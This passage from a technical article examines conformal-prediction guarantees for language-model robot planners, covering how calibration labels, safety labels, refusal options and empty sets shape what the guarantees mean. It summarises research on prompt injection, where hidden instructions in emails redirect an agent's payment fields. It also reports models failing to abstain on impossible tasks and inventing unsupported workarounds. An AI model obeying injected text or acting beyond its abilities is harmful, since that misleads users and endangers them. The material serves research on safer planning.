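The two conformal methods differ by only 3 percentage points in success rate but by about 20 in the rate of exact sets. The over-asking rates are consistent with 78 unambiguous tasks, of which KnowNo asked about 40 and introspective planning about 5. KnowNo took unsafe actions without asking slightly less often, but the difference is one scenario in 200.

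KnowNo was wrong in over a third of the cases in which it was certain. Its success rate could still be 84.5% because in most cases it was uncertain and asked for help.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, KnowNo's success rate was again 84.5%, but it asked for help in 94% of scenarios and produced exact sets in only 10%. A success rate close to the target is therefore evidence that the calibration worked, but it is little evidence of whether the planner understood the instruction.

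Direct prediction had the best figures on almost every measure, but it offers no guarantee and no way to set the error level. Its advantage in exact sets may come partly from the labels. The explanations in its prompt came from lists of all valid options, which the exact-set measure also checks for, whereas the conformal threshold was fitted to intended options. Both GPT models are old, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes about bowls.

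### Unsafe options in successful sets

On the safety-critical scenarios alone, KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo had a success rate of 83%, yet 64% of its sets contained a potentially unsafe option. These percentages add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sets counted as successes and also contained such an option, which is more than half of all the successes.

The robot does not necessarily carry out an unsafe option in the set. KnowNo asked for help in 78% of these scenarios. In the mixed test data, 7% of its sets contained an unsafe option, but it was certain of an unsafe action in only 1% of scenarios. In the remaining cases, safety depended on the person who answered. A user who does not know that metal is dangerous in a microwave could take the question "the metal bowl or the ceramic one?" to mean that both are fine.

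Direct prediction with introspective planning reduced the share of sets with an unsafe option from 64% to 6% and had a success rate of 93%. The method did not use a conformal threshold, so the improvement came from better reasoning about the options.

### A guarantee that the question is clear

If the robot relies on asking questions to avoid mistakes, designers might want a guarantee about the questions. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) gives one for a chatbot. It is a general framework for applying conformal methods to the outputs of generative models, and its users supply their own acceptance rule.

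The chatbot receives a question that may be ambiguous. At each step it either answers or asks for another detail, and a language model merges the details so far into one clearer question. In a separate call, the model scores the clarity of this question from 0 to 1, and the chatbot answers as soon as the score exceeds a calibrated threshold. The label is 1 if the question is unambiguous by then, and 0 otherwise. The probability that the chatbot asks enough clarifying questions before answering is therefore at least the chosen level.

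Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used 316 conversations from ClariQ, a collection of questions and clarifications. They treated the last question in each conversation as the unambiguous one, so the label records whether the chatbot waited until the final turn to answer. The label does not depend on what the answer says, so a wrong answer or a refusal counts as a success if the question is clear. The prompt for writing answers includes a stock reply for clear questions that require information the model cannot access.

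Before moving, a robot with the same kind of guarantee would usually find out that the user wants the ceramic bowl. But it could then pick up the metal bowl without violating the guarantee.

The framework can also certify results. In another experiment, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues had an agent attempt each website task up to ten times, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each attempt completed the task. The guarantee therefore covers how often the selected attempts include one that GPT-4.1 judged successful. The two experiments use the same calibration procedure but certify different things because their labels differ.

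### Putting safety into the labels

Designers can label for safety directly. KnowNo's kitchen data are already labelled this way for some requests, and Safe Mobile Manipulation does this for many more. If labellers mark only safe actions as right, a robot that is left with a single, unsafe option and acts on it has failed, and the guarantee limits how often this happens.

Labellers then have to know about hazards. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a user wants to warm up food in the microwave, and there are plastic, ceramic and melamine plates on the counter. The entry lists the plastic and ceramic plates as valid and omits the melamine one without explanation. Melamine is unsuitable for microwaves, but a labeller who thinks of it as ordinary hard plastic would mark it as valid.

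The scene description also has to contain the facts needed to label each option. Only some plastics are microwave-safe, so "plastic bowl" is not enough to decide. A ceramic bowl is a poor choice if there is a metal spoon in it. Labellers who see only the text will label the typical case, so the guarantee will apply to typical bowls.

Safety labels also need a rule for conflicts with the user's wishes. For a choice between a metal and a plastic bowl, the data are labelled on the assumption that a user who says "the bowl" would accept the safe one. If the user explicitly asks for the metal bowl, the intended option and the safe option cannot be the same, and there may be no safe option. Labellers may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

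Even perfect safety labels would not remove unsafe options from the set. In the example with three bowls, the model gives 0.45 to metal, 0.30 to plastic and 0.15 to ceramic. No cut-off on these confidences keeps the plastic or the ceramic bowl and drops the metal one. The planner needs either a score that ranks unsafe actions lower, which the reasoning step in introspective planning tries to provide, or a separate safety check. To calibrate this check, labellers must judge every listed action instead of marking one right answer. With four generated actions in each of 400 scenarios, that is 1,600 safety judgements.

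### Limiting how often something unacceptable gets through

A guarantee for such a check would limit how often an unacceptable option passes, whereas coverage limits how often an acceptable one is missing. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) develops a guarantee of this kind for agents that use software tools. The agent acts by filling in fields, such as the recipient and text of an email, and attackers try to influence these fields by hiding instructions in the pages or emails the agent reads.

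Rahman and colleagues call a field "violated" when untrusted input changes its value against the user's intent. For example, an agent paying an invoice may properly take the amount from an email, but if hidden text in the email replaces the account number, the account field is violated.

This definition depends on where a value came from and whether the user intended it, not on the harm the value could do. If a user knowingly asks the agent to pay a fraudster, no field is violated. Under the same rule, a kitchen robot would have to ignore a stranger's note redirecting it to the metal bowl, but it could obey a user who asked for that bowl.

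The method scores each field by how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced it and allows fields that score at or below a threshold. It sets the threshold with the rule that Li and colleagues apply to missing answers, counting a calibration field as a failure if it is both violated and allowed.

Rahman and colleagues apply the rule separately to each role a field can have, such as "target" for recipients and accounts, or "content" for the text of a message. An overall limit can be met even when fields in a rare role fail often. Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in their tests, so an overall limit of 1% would allow violations in up to 0.01/0.12, or about 8%, of target fields. In one test with GPT-4o, an overall limit of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate limits let through none.

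Setting a separate limit for each role requires enough labelled examples of that role. With n labelled fields, the smallest possible limit is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 fields, or about 300 for 95% confidence in the limit. The researchers had only about 91 fields for credentials, such as passwords, even after combining the data from six models. That was enough for a limit of about 3% at that confidence level.

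The guarantee applies to the rate of violations among fields of a given kind, not to the safety of any individual tool call. It also doesn't cover the choice of tool, the order of calls or actions that the agent fails to take. In the main comparison, the method changed or blocked about 31% of harmless fields.

Designers of a kitchen robot could set a similar limit on how often its sets contain an unsafe option when the request is potentially dangerous. With KnowNo's mix of instructions, only about 57 of 400 calibration scenarios would involve such a request. Even if none of those 57 sets contained an unsafe option, the lowest limit they could support would be 1/58, about 1.7%.

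## When several options are acceptable

If a Coke and a Sprite are on the table and a user says "bring me a soda", the person labelling the scenario may accept either drink. Split conformal prediction needs one nonconformity score per calibration scenario, so the designers need a rule for turning several acceptable options into one score. The rule affects both the threshold and the meaning of the guarantee.

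### Calibrating on the highest-scored acceptable option

KnowNo's basic guarantee assumes one correct option per list. In their Proposition 3, Ren and colleagues extend it to lists with a set Y of acceptable options. They take the acceptable option to which the model gives the most confidence and treat it as the label, so the score is

s = 1 − max { f(x)_y : y ∈ Y }.

Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.70 to bringing the Coke and 0.15 to bringing the Sprite. The derived label is the Coke, so the score is 0.30. The confidence in the Sprite does not affect the calibration.

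The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the prediction set contains the highest-scored acceptable option with probability at least 1 − ε. This is equivalent to containing at least one acceptable option, because the planner keeps everything above the cut-off. If the Sprite passes with 0.15, the Coke passes too. When several options remain, the person picks any acceptable one, so the step from coverage to task completion works as before. (In plans of several steps, the person must pick the highest-scored acceptable option, a condition that Wang and colleagues also impose in S-ATLAS.)

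The designers use the model's confidences to help choose the label, then measure the confidences against that label. This does not break exchangeability, because each score depends only on its own scenario. If someone marked the acceptable options in 400 calibration scenarios and in the new one, and applied the same rule to all 401, reordering the scenarios would reorder the scores in the same way. So if the scenarios are exchangeable, the scores are too. Ren and colleagues give the argument for independent draws, where applying one fixed function to independent, identically distributed scenarios produces independent, identically distributed results. Only the proof refers to the new scenario's acceptable options, so nobody has to know them when the robot is in use.

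The argument would fail if a labeller chose between Coke and Sprite by looking at other scenarios, for instance to keep the two drinks balanced in the calibration set. It would also fail if the calibration labellers accepted more options than the robot's eventual users.

### At least one, a drawn one, or all of them

Designers could instead pick one acceptable option at random, or require the set to contain all of them. To cover all of them, they calibrate on the acceptable option with the lowest confidence, since the others pass whenever that one does.

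| Calibrated on | Score for the soda request | What the set contains with probability 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored acceptable option | 0.30 | At least one acceptable option |
| Randomly drawn acceptable option | 0.30 or 0.85 | The drawn option |
| All acceptable options | 0.85 | Every acceptable option on the list |

In any scenario, the score for the highest-scored option is at most the score for a drawn one, which is at most the score for all of them. The thresholds follow the same order, so the sets never shrink from one row to the next.

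To see the effect on a threshold, suppose that 400 calibration scenarios consist of three kinds of request:

- 250 clear requests, with one acceptable option at 0.80 and nothing else above 0.10.
- 50 hard requests, with one acceptable option at 0.40 and a wrong one at 0.45.
- 100 soda requests, with the Coke at 0.70 and the Sprite at 0.15.

With ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st score. Suppose also that the random draw picks each drink 50 times.

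| Calibrated on | Threshold | Cut-off on confidence | Set for a soda request | Share of scenarios in which the robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored acceptable option | 0.30 | 0.70 | Coke | 12.5% |
| Randomly drawn acceptable option | 0.60 | 0.40 | Coke | 12.5% |
| All acceptable options | 0.85 | 0.15 | Coke and Sprite | 37.5% |

When the highest-scored option is used as the label, the sets for the hard requests are empty. The robot asks for help, but the person has nothing to choose from. Under the other two rules, the sets for these requests contain both the right and the wrong option, so the person can choose the right one.

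Calibrating on a drawn option does not ensure that the robot offers the Sprite. The sets contain the drawn option in 350 of 400 scenarios (87.5%), which meets the target, but they miss it whenever the Sprite was drawn. The guarantee is an average over all requests, and here all the allowed failures fall on the soda requests.

The meaning of a drawn label also depends on who or what draws it. If software picks a drink at random, the label doesn't reflect anybody's wishes. If the label is the drink that a particular user wanted, the guarantee covers users' wishes in the proportions in which they occur. A vote among several labellers loses those proportions. If six in ten people would mean the Coke, the Coke wins every time and the score is always 0.30. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this effect when classifying skin conditions,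 where experts often disagree. With voted labels and a target of 72%, coverage of the experts' own labels fell short by 10% on average. To correct this, they draw several labels for each calibration example from the distribution of expert opinions.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* covers all acceptable options, and contrasts this with KnowNo's rule. It argues that a robot should show the user the plausible choices instead of guessing what the user left unstated, so that the user can choose quickly. In the soda example, this makes the robot ask three times as often. The lower cut-off also applies to every other request, so any wrong option with a confidence of 0.15 or more would now stay in the set.

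Even a set with every acceptable option may contain irrelevant ones. Liang and colleagues also tried calibrating on the exact set of acceptable options. For each subset of the list, the model gives its confidence that the subset contains all the acceptable options and no others, and the planner keeps the subsets that pass a calibrated threshold. With five options, the model must score 31 non-empty subsets. The robot counts as certain only if one subset remains and it contains a single option. Liang and colleagues found that the results were usually conservative and not as good as those from calibrating on one intended option.

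### Expanded admission

Before KnowNo, *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) presented a method that counts a prediction set as successful if it contains at least one acceptable answer. The method was developed for tasks such as finding a sentence in Wikipedia that confirms or refutes a claim, where many sentences may be acceptable but a dataset often records only one or a few. Starting from a recorded answer, it uses a fixed test, called an admission function, to determine which other answers are also acceptable.

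They calibrate on the lowest nonconformity score among the admissible answers, which is equivalent to KnowNo's use of the highest confidence among them. Their proof requires only exchangeable data and also shows that the prediction sets are on average no larger than those from standard calibration on the recorded answer.

In the experiments, the standard method calibrated on one acceptable answer drawn at random. (Fisch and colleagues report that calibrating on all the given answers generally did worse.) The table shows the results for a 90% target.

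| Task | Drawn answer: sets with an acceptable answer | Drawn answer: average set size | Best-scored answer: sets with an acceptable answer | Best-scored answer: average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 98% | 1,246 | 90% | 198 |
| Finding evidence for a claim | 98% | 13.8 | 90% | 4.0 |
| Screening molecules for drug discovery | 99% | 430 | 90% | 84 |

Calibrating on a randomly drawn answer made the sets three to six times as large and raised the success rate above the target. The models are old, but both methods used the same scores, so the difference comes from the calibration rule. A planner with five options gains less in set size from avoiding this rule, but more of its sets shrink from two options to one, which lets the robot act without asking.

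Fisch and colleagues state that success requires only one admissible answer, "without any preference as to which element". That is reasonable for evidence, because a reader checking a claim can use any sentence that settles it, but a person who asks for a soda may have a preference.

### The user who wanted the Sprite

Suppose half of the people who ask for a soda want the Sprite and would be unhappy with anything else, but the labellers have marked both drinks as acceptable. The planner calibrated on the highest-scored option keeps only the Coke and brings it without asking. In the example, 87.5% of the sets contain an option that the labellers consider acceptable, but only 75% contain one that the user does, because the planner fails the 50 people who wanted the Sprite as well as the 50 hard requests. No test on data with the same labels would reveal this difference.

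The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that new scenarios will meet the labellers' standard. An owner who reads "85% of tasks completed" will probably assume that those tasks were completed as the users wanted.

Some researchers label their data as if a robot should always ask when two options fit the words. The annotation guidelines of *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, tell annotators to imagine a stranger giving the instruction, and say that tasks that depend on the user's preferences always need clarification. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) treats "bring me a drink" as a request for one particular object, so if there are several drinks, the robot cannot identify the right one without asking.

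Always asking has a cost too, because people are sometimes really indifferent. Someone who is thirsty may not care which can arrives, and a question about it is a small nuisance with no benefit. The calibration data in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* include the instruction "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", labelled as ambiguous between the left and the right bin. A planner that meets its target on such data will usually ask which bin, although the user has just said that any will do. (The bins in that experiment were marked "clean" and "dirty", so a user who had noticed the signs might still care.)

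### Data that could separate indifference from a hidden preference

An indifferent user and one who wants only Sprite may both say "bring me a soda", so the wording doesn't show whether a Coke would also be acceptable. Recording the drink each user chose doesn't show this either, because an indifferent user who happens to name the Sprite leaves the same record as someone who would refuse the Coke. Calibrating on that record gives a score of 0.85 in both cases.

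The designers would have to record in the calibration data, for each listed option, whether the person who gave the instruction would accept it. An indifferent user accepts both drinks, while a Sprite drinker accepts only Sprite. The designers can then apply KnowNo's rule to each user's own set of acceptable options, which gives a score of 0.30 for the indifferent user and 0.85 for the Sprite drinker. The guarantee is then that the prediction set contains at least one option this user would accept. The mathematics stays the same. Ren and colleagues already define a goal as a set of acceptable outcomes, and *Conformal Language Modeling* allows the acceptance rule to vary with a randomly chosen annotator's reference answer.

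Better labels alone do not make the robot ask. In the mixed example, the threshold rises far enough to keep the Sprite only if at least 60 of the 100 people who ask for a soda would refuse the Coke, because the target allows 59 scores above the threshold. If the designers calibrate on the 100 soda requests alone, 15 such people are enough. The robot then asks everyone who wants a soda, including those who would accept either, because it receives the same text from all of them. To treat them differently, it would need information in the prompt that distinguishes them, such as the user's past choices or an instruction like "any soda is fine".

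If asking every user about every option is impractical, designers could check the labellers' rule on a smaller sample. Fisch and colleagues sketch such a correction for an admission function that makes mistakes. They measure how often the highest-scoring answer the function admits is actually unacceptable, then multiply the coverage by the share of cases without this mistake. If the labellers' rule makes this mistake in 5% of scenarios, a planner needs a coverage of 0.85/0.95, or about 89.5%, to satisfy users 85% of the time.

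This correction assumes that the rule is not wrong more often when the model is confident. The soda example violates this assumption because the model is confident about the Coke in exactly the scenarios where some users would refuse it. The rule is wrong in 12.5% of scenarios, so the corrected figure is 0.875 × 0.875, or about 77%, but the true figure is 75%.

### An acceptable option must still be on the list

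Proposition 3 uses the best of the acceptable options, so the list must include at least one. If the model lists neither soda and there is no catch-all option, the coverage ceiling applies as before.

A reported success rate can easily exclude the cases in which no candidate is correct, as it does in the experiments by Fisch and colleagues. For question answering, they considered 5,000 candidate answers per question and discarded the questions for which none was correct, which left 2,895 of 3,610 test questions, or about 80%. The 90% success rate applies only to the remaining questions. Over all the test questions, it amounts to about 72%.

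A promise to cover all acceptable options has the same limit, because it applies only to options on the list. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes a robot that has to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side. If every action it samples uses the right-hand hole, a left-handed user's option is missing, and the set can include only the right-hand hole and "none of the above". For the soda request, if the list had the Coke but not the Sprite, a planner could satisfy the strictest of the three promises by offering only the Coke.

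## When none of the options is safe

If the model lists the Coke and leaves out the Sprite, the robot can at least bring a drink. In other scenarios, the robot should not carry out any action on the list. There are three such situations, and each calls for a different response:

- The model missed a safe action. The user wants soup heated and a ceramic bowl is on the counter, but every listed action uses the metal bowl. The robot should ask, so that the person can name the ceramic bowl.
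- The instruction is unsafe. The user says "put the metal bowl in the microwave", so no action is both safe and what the user asked for. The robot should refuse.
- The robot is incapable. The user wants the ceramic bowl heated, but the robot cannot grip it. The robot should stop and hand the task to a person, or learn the missing skill.

### Labels for asking, refusing and stopping

Designers who find such scenarios in their calibration data can drop them, label them with the catch-all option, or add a dedicated option such as "refuse" or "stop" to every list. If they drop the scenarios, the planner is not calibrated for them. It still keeps any option that passes the threshold, so if only the metal bowl passes, the robot heats it.

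The table shows what happens under the other two treatments when the prediction set contains only the labelled option, assuming the robot asks for help when only the catch-all remains.

| Situation | Catch-all as the label | Dedicated option as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Missed safe action | The robot asks, and the person names the safe action | No dedicated option needed |
| Unsafe instruction | The robot asks, and the person may repeat the instruction | "Refuse": the robot declines and gives the reason |
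| Incapable robot | The robot asks, and the person may name an action it cannot perform | "Stop": the robot hands over the task |

Liang and colleagues use the catch-all for refusals. For their safety data, they prompt the model to select "an option not listed here" if the instruction is unsafe. In one printed example, the user wants a shirt dried in the microwave, and the model outputs an explanation of the hazard and selects the catch-all. The catch-all therefore covers both scenarios where the right action is unlisted and scenarios where no action is right. When the catch-all is correct, KnowNo relies on a person to supply an action, and if the instruction was unsafe, that person is often the one who gave it. If the user insists on the metal bowl, it still ends up in the microwave even though the prediction set contained the right label.

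A "refuse" option avoids this when it is the only option left, because the robot can decline. If the set contains both "refuse" and "heat the metal bowl", the usual rule would let the user choose between them. Designers could instead have the robot refuse whenever "refuse" is in the set. It would then obey an unsafe instruction only if the threshold had removed "refuse", and coverage limits such cases to at most a fraction ε of all scenarios. But coverage does not limit unnecessary refusals. With the cut-off of 0.21 from the bowl example, a confidence of 0.25 in "refuse" would block a harmless request.

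The limit on how often the planner obeys unsafe instructions, like coverage, is an average over all requests, so it guarantees little for rare unsafe instructions unless designers calibrate on them separately.

### Whether planners recognise that they should stop

A "stop" or "refuse" option is useful only if the model gives it enough confidence. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models decline to act, using 6,069 instructions about 1,250 images from robotics datasets. A robot should not act on any of these instructions without more information. Some referred to an absent object or could have referred to any of several objects. Others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or required a sense the robot lacks, such as smelling whether an orange had gone bad.

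Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six main models but abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. GPT-5.4 often invented a workaround, such as squeezing an object to measure something the robot had no sensor for. Models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less when given more reasoning effort.

Much of this failure came from the prompt. When Yeke and colleagues told the models that they could abstain and gave examples, the rate at which Gemini Robotics abstained on 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. But a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the test does not measure how many reasonable requests the new prompt would block. It also leaves out harmful instructions, so the results may not apply to a request to heat a metal bowl.

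### A limit on acting alone

Suppose that every calibration scenario has a right label. This is a safe action that fits the instruction if the list has one, and otherwise the catch-all, "refuse" or "stop". Suppose also that the robot asks for help when only the catch-all remains. Let W be the event that the robot carries out an unacceptable action without asking. The prediction set then contains that action and nothing else, so the threshold must have excluded the right label. Therefore

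P(W) ≤ P(right label not in the set) ≤ ε.

If several listed actions are acceptable, the argument works with the highest-scored of them as the label. Unlike the task-completion guarantee of Ren and colleagues, the bound on W does not require the person to answer correctly, because W involves only cases where the robot acts without asking.

Now suppose that the designers dropped the scenarios with no acceptable action, which occur with frequency m, and offer no catch-all or stop option. Calibration limits wrong solo actions to a fraction ε of the remaining scenarios. In the dropped ones, the robot might act alone every time, so the bound weakens to

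P(W) ≤ (1 − m)ε + m.

| Frequency of dropped scenarios (m) | Bound at ε = 0.15 | Bound at ε = 0.05 | Bound at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.167 | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| 0.12 | 0.252 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| 0.25 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 0.258 |

With m = 0.12, making the error level ε 15 times stricter only halves the bound, from about 25% to 13%. The true rate may be lower. If the robot acts alone in only a fraction r of the dropped scenarios, the last term is m × r instead of m. A stricter ε usually lowers r, because it produces larger sets and the robot then asks more questions, but r can't be estimated from the calibration data, which contain none of the dropped scenarios.

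Monitoring the robot while it moves does not necessarily fill this gap. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a detector whose threshold is set using only successful runs. Its conformal guarantee limits how often the detector raises an alarm during runs that would have succeeded, but not how often it misses runs that will fail, because the calibration data contain no failed runs.

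The bound on W also does not cover the options shown to a person. If the set contains both the metal bowl and the catch-all, the robot does not act alone, but the person may still choose the metal bowl.

The bound limits errors as a share of all scenarios, not of those in which the robot acts unsupervised. In Liang and colleagues' GPT-4 Turbo tests, more than a third of KnowNo's unsupervised choices were wrong, but these errors made up at most 8% of all scenarios, well within an error level of 15%.

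### Empty prediction sets

When no option passes the threshold, KnowNo requests help, and the person halts the robot because there are no options to choose from. Liang and colleagues' algorithm also requests further instructions in this case.

An empty set never contains the right label, so it uses up part of the permitted error. The robot cannot both have an empty set and act alone on a wrong option, which gives

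P(W) + P(empty set) ≤ ε.

Designers can count empty sets during deployment without labelling anything. If 5% of sets are empty and ε is 0.15, the planner can act wrongly on its own in at most 10% of scenarios.

However, an empty set does not reliably show that every option is unsafe. KnowNo's five confidences add up to one, so at least one is 0.20 or more. With a cut-off of 0.21, the set is empty only if all five lie between 0.16 and 0.21. With a cut-off of 0.70, it is empty whenever the top option has less than 0.70. In both cases, the set is empty because the model's confidence is spread across the options. If the model lists four unsafe actions and gives one of them high confidence, the set may contain only that action, in which case the robot carries it out.

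Designers could keep the top-scored option whenever the set would be empty. This cannot reduce coverage, and the bound of ε on wrong solo actions still holds. But the robot would then act alone in those cases instead of stopping, unless the top option was the catch-all.

### Rejecting every sampled movement

A planner can reject every option if it scores each action separately instead of dividing a total of one among them. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score with models that convert camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Other systems sample several movements and execute the best-scoring one, even if all of them are unsafe. BOKBO adds a small neural network that predicts whether the selected movement would press too hard on something. The robot executes the movement only if the predicted risk is at or below a calibrated threshold, and otherwise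 abstains.

In simulated pick-and-place tasks with eight samples per decision, 8.6% of movements broke the force limit when the robot always acted. With BOKBO and ε = 0.05, the robot acted in 80% of cases and 3.1% of the executed movements broke the limit. With a perfect detector, it would have acted in 91% of cases, so more than half of the abstentions were unnecessary.

*BOKBO* states its theorem for the share of executed movements that are violations. But its calibration rule limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, which is the quantity in the bound on W. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* draws the same distinction for question answering. If the robot acts 80% of the time, a 5% limit on all decisions allows violations in up to 6.25% of executed movements, so the theorem does not follow from the rule. In the experiments, the violation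 rate among executed movements stayed within 5% in 86% of random data splits with a smaller dataset and in 94% with a larger one. For the ketchup task alone, it stayed within 5% in only 71% of splits with the larger dataset. With a separate threshold for each task, the rate stayed within 5% in at least 93% of splits for every task, but the robot acted less often.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the samples could serve as a warning. They created the samples by adding random noise to one movement. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with violations. When the variation came from the model's own sampling, disagreement predicted safety to some extent, but less well than the trained predictor did. Similarity among the options is therefore weak evidence that any of them is safe.

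The results also depend on the definition of "unsafe". With a single limit of 50 newtons for all objects, 45% of movements counted as violations, as did 92% of expert demonstrations with the butter. The researchers then set each task's limit from the forces that experts normally use, which produced the 8.6% rate.

### Acting, asking or learning

A robot that lacks a skill can sometimes learn it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, published in February 2026, presents Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which uses conformal prediction to choose whether to carry out an action, ask the user a question or request a demonstration.

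The planner's options are descriptions of what the robot would do. A control program trained on demonstrations samples ten movements, and a learned simulator predicts what the cameras would see after each. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, for example that the block ends up in the right-hand hole. The software merges equivalent descriptions and adds "none of the above", and another model assigns a confidence to each option. For calibration, a person marks every description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above" if none does. That last label is used to represent incapability, although it means only that none of the ten sampled movements was suitable, and another sample might have worked.

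UPS has a rule for each of three outcomes:

- If a single movement remains, the robot executes it.
- If several options remain, the robot asks a question, adds the answer to the instruction and scores the options again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over by remote control to correct the robot's movement, and an additional neural network learns from the corrections.

To score the options, UPS has the model list the user's possible intentions, estimate how likely each is, and judge the options under each one. In the earlier example, the user asks the robot to put the block in the hole on their dominant-hand side, and every sample uses the right-hand hole. If the model gives 0.6 to a right-handed user and 0.4 to a left-handed one, the right-hand hole could receive 0.6 and "none of the above" 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks the user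 to clarify. If the user turns out to be left-handed, the second round should leave only "none of the above", and the robot then requests a demonstration, which takes the user more effort than answering a question.

The prediction set can be empty, but the paper gives no rule for that case. With 80 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 69th-lowest score. Based on the reported distribution of scores, this threshold is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the cut-off on confidence is between 0.3 and 0.5. If the confidences of three options sum to one, a cut-off above one third can exclude all three. Asking the user, as KnowNo does, would be a sensible default.

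The researchers tested UPS on a simulated task in which it had to place a nut on a peg. They also tested it on two tasks with a real arm, which had to place a cup in one of two bins or insert a block into one of two holes. Half of the instructions were ambiguous. The table compares UPS with Forewarn, an earlier method that also selects among sampled movements but does not calibrate the model's confidence. Each row covers 40 trials.

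| Task and method | Acted correctly | Rightly asked for help | Acted and failed | Asked for help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, Forewarn | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Cup, UPS before learning | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Cup, UPS after learning | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Simulation, Forewarn | 13 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Simulation, UPS before learning | 23 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Simulation, UPS after learning | 27 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

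The guarantee is about choosing the right response, so a justified request for help counts as a success. UPS responded correctly in 36 of 40 cup trials before learning and 34 after. In simulation, the counts were 32 before learning and 33 after, slightly below the target of 34, but a shortfall this small could easily be due to chance.

Learning made the robot with the cup more successful, but the robot also stopped asking for help, and its failed actions rose from three to six. Six is exactly 15% of the trials, the most the error level allows. In simulation, failed actions fell from six to four. These numbers are too small to show whether learning makes wrong actions taken without help more or less common.

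UPS needed less human effort than two other ways of collecting corrections. On the cup task, people intervened during 6% of the robot's time steps on average, with each clarifying question counted as one step. The rate was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help when several copies of its control program disagreed. On the block task, the three rates were 5%, 6% and 26%.

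In the real-robot calibration data, none of the sampled movements achieved the placing step for 10 of the 40 clear instructions. If the researchers had calibrated on clear instructions alone, dropped these ten and left out the option "none of the above", the bound on how often the robot acts wrongly without help would have risen from 15% to about 36%.

Even with these labels, the robot can fail, because the guarantee assumes that the simulator predicts the right outcome and that the description is accurate. The experiments also contained no unsafe instructions. If designers gave the request for a metal bowl in the microwave the same "none of the above" label, the robot would respond to a set with only that label by asking the user to demonstrate the action it should refuse. A planner that can learn from its users therefore needs separate labels for tasks it cannot do and tasks it should refuse.

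## Wrong, disputed and machine-made labels

A "refuse" or "stop" label protects the user only if labellers apply it in the right scenarios. If a labeller mistakenly marks the metal bowl as the right choice for the microwave, calibration treats that label like any other. Coverage means that, with probability 1 − ε, the prediction set contains an option that the same labelling process would mark as right. Labelling mistakes don't break this guarantee if they are equally likely in calibration and new scenarios, because they then don't disturb exchangeability.

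To say anything about truly acceptable options, designers need to know more about the mistakes. Call it a false pass if the prediction set contains an option that the labelling process accepts, but none that is truly acceptable. Then

P(truly covered) ≥ 1 − ε − P(false pass).

The bound makes no assumption about why labellers go wrong, but nobody can calculate its last term from the calibration labels alone.

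### Strict and lenient acceptance rules

If the acceptance rule makes no false passes, meaning that it never accepts an unacceptable output, then a guarantee calibrated with the rule also holds for true acceptability. *Conformal Language Modeling* proves this in Corollary A.1. Let A(y) be 1 if output y is truly acceptable and 0 otherwise, let Ā(y) be the rule's verdict, and suppose that Ā(y) ≤ A(y) for every y. Any set that contains an output the rule accepts then also contains a truly acceptable one. The true failure rate is therefore no higher than the failure rate under the rule, whatever the thresholds, so keeping the rate under the rule below ε also keeps the true rate below ε.

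The same holds for KnowNo's calibration on the highest-scored acceptable option, because marking fewer options as right never lowers a scenario's score.

A more lenient rule does not give this protection. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new prediction sets pass the rule, as a 90% target requires, and the rule gives the wrong result for 50 sets.

| Acceptance rule | Sets that pass | Sets it misjudges | Sets with a truly acceptable option |
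|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 900 | None | 900 |
| Too strict | 900 | 50 that fail despite containing an acceptable option | 950 |
| Too lenient | 900 | 50 that pass without containing one | 850 |

With the lenient rule, the stated 90% is really 85%. Designers may not notice, because the rule also produces smaller sets and fewer requests for help, which look like improvements.

A strict labeling rule leads to larger sets or requires more samples, and it can make a feasible target look impossible. In the earlier example, 48 of 400 lists contained no acceptable option. If a strict rule also rejects every option on another 24 lists, only 328 usable scores remain. The threshold for ε = 0.15 is the 341st score, so the planner keeps every option on every list, although an exact rule would have given a finite threshold.

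The corollary concerns only whether a set contains at least one acceptable option. If designers promise to show the user all acceptable options, a rule that recognises the Coke but not the Sprite lets the planner drop the Sprite. A catch-all such as "an option not listed here" causes a different problem. When a strict rule rejects every listed action, the labeller marks the catch-all as right, even though a listed action would have served. The rule is then too lenient about the catch-all, and a set containing only that option counts as covered. If the robot asks for help in such cases, it asks unnecessarily.

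### Rules that are too strict and too lenient at once

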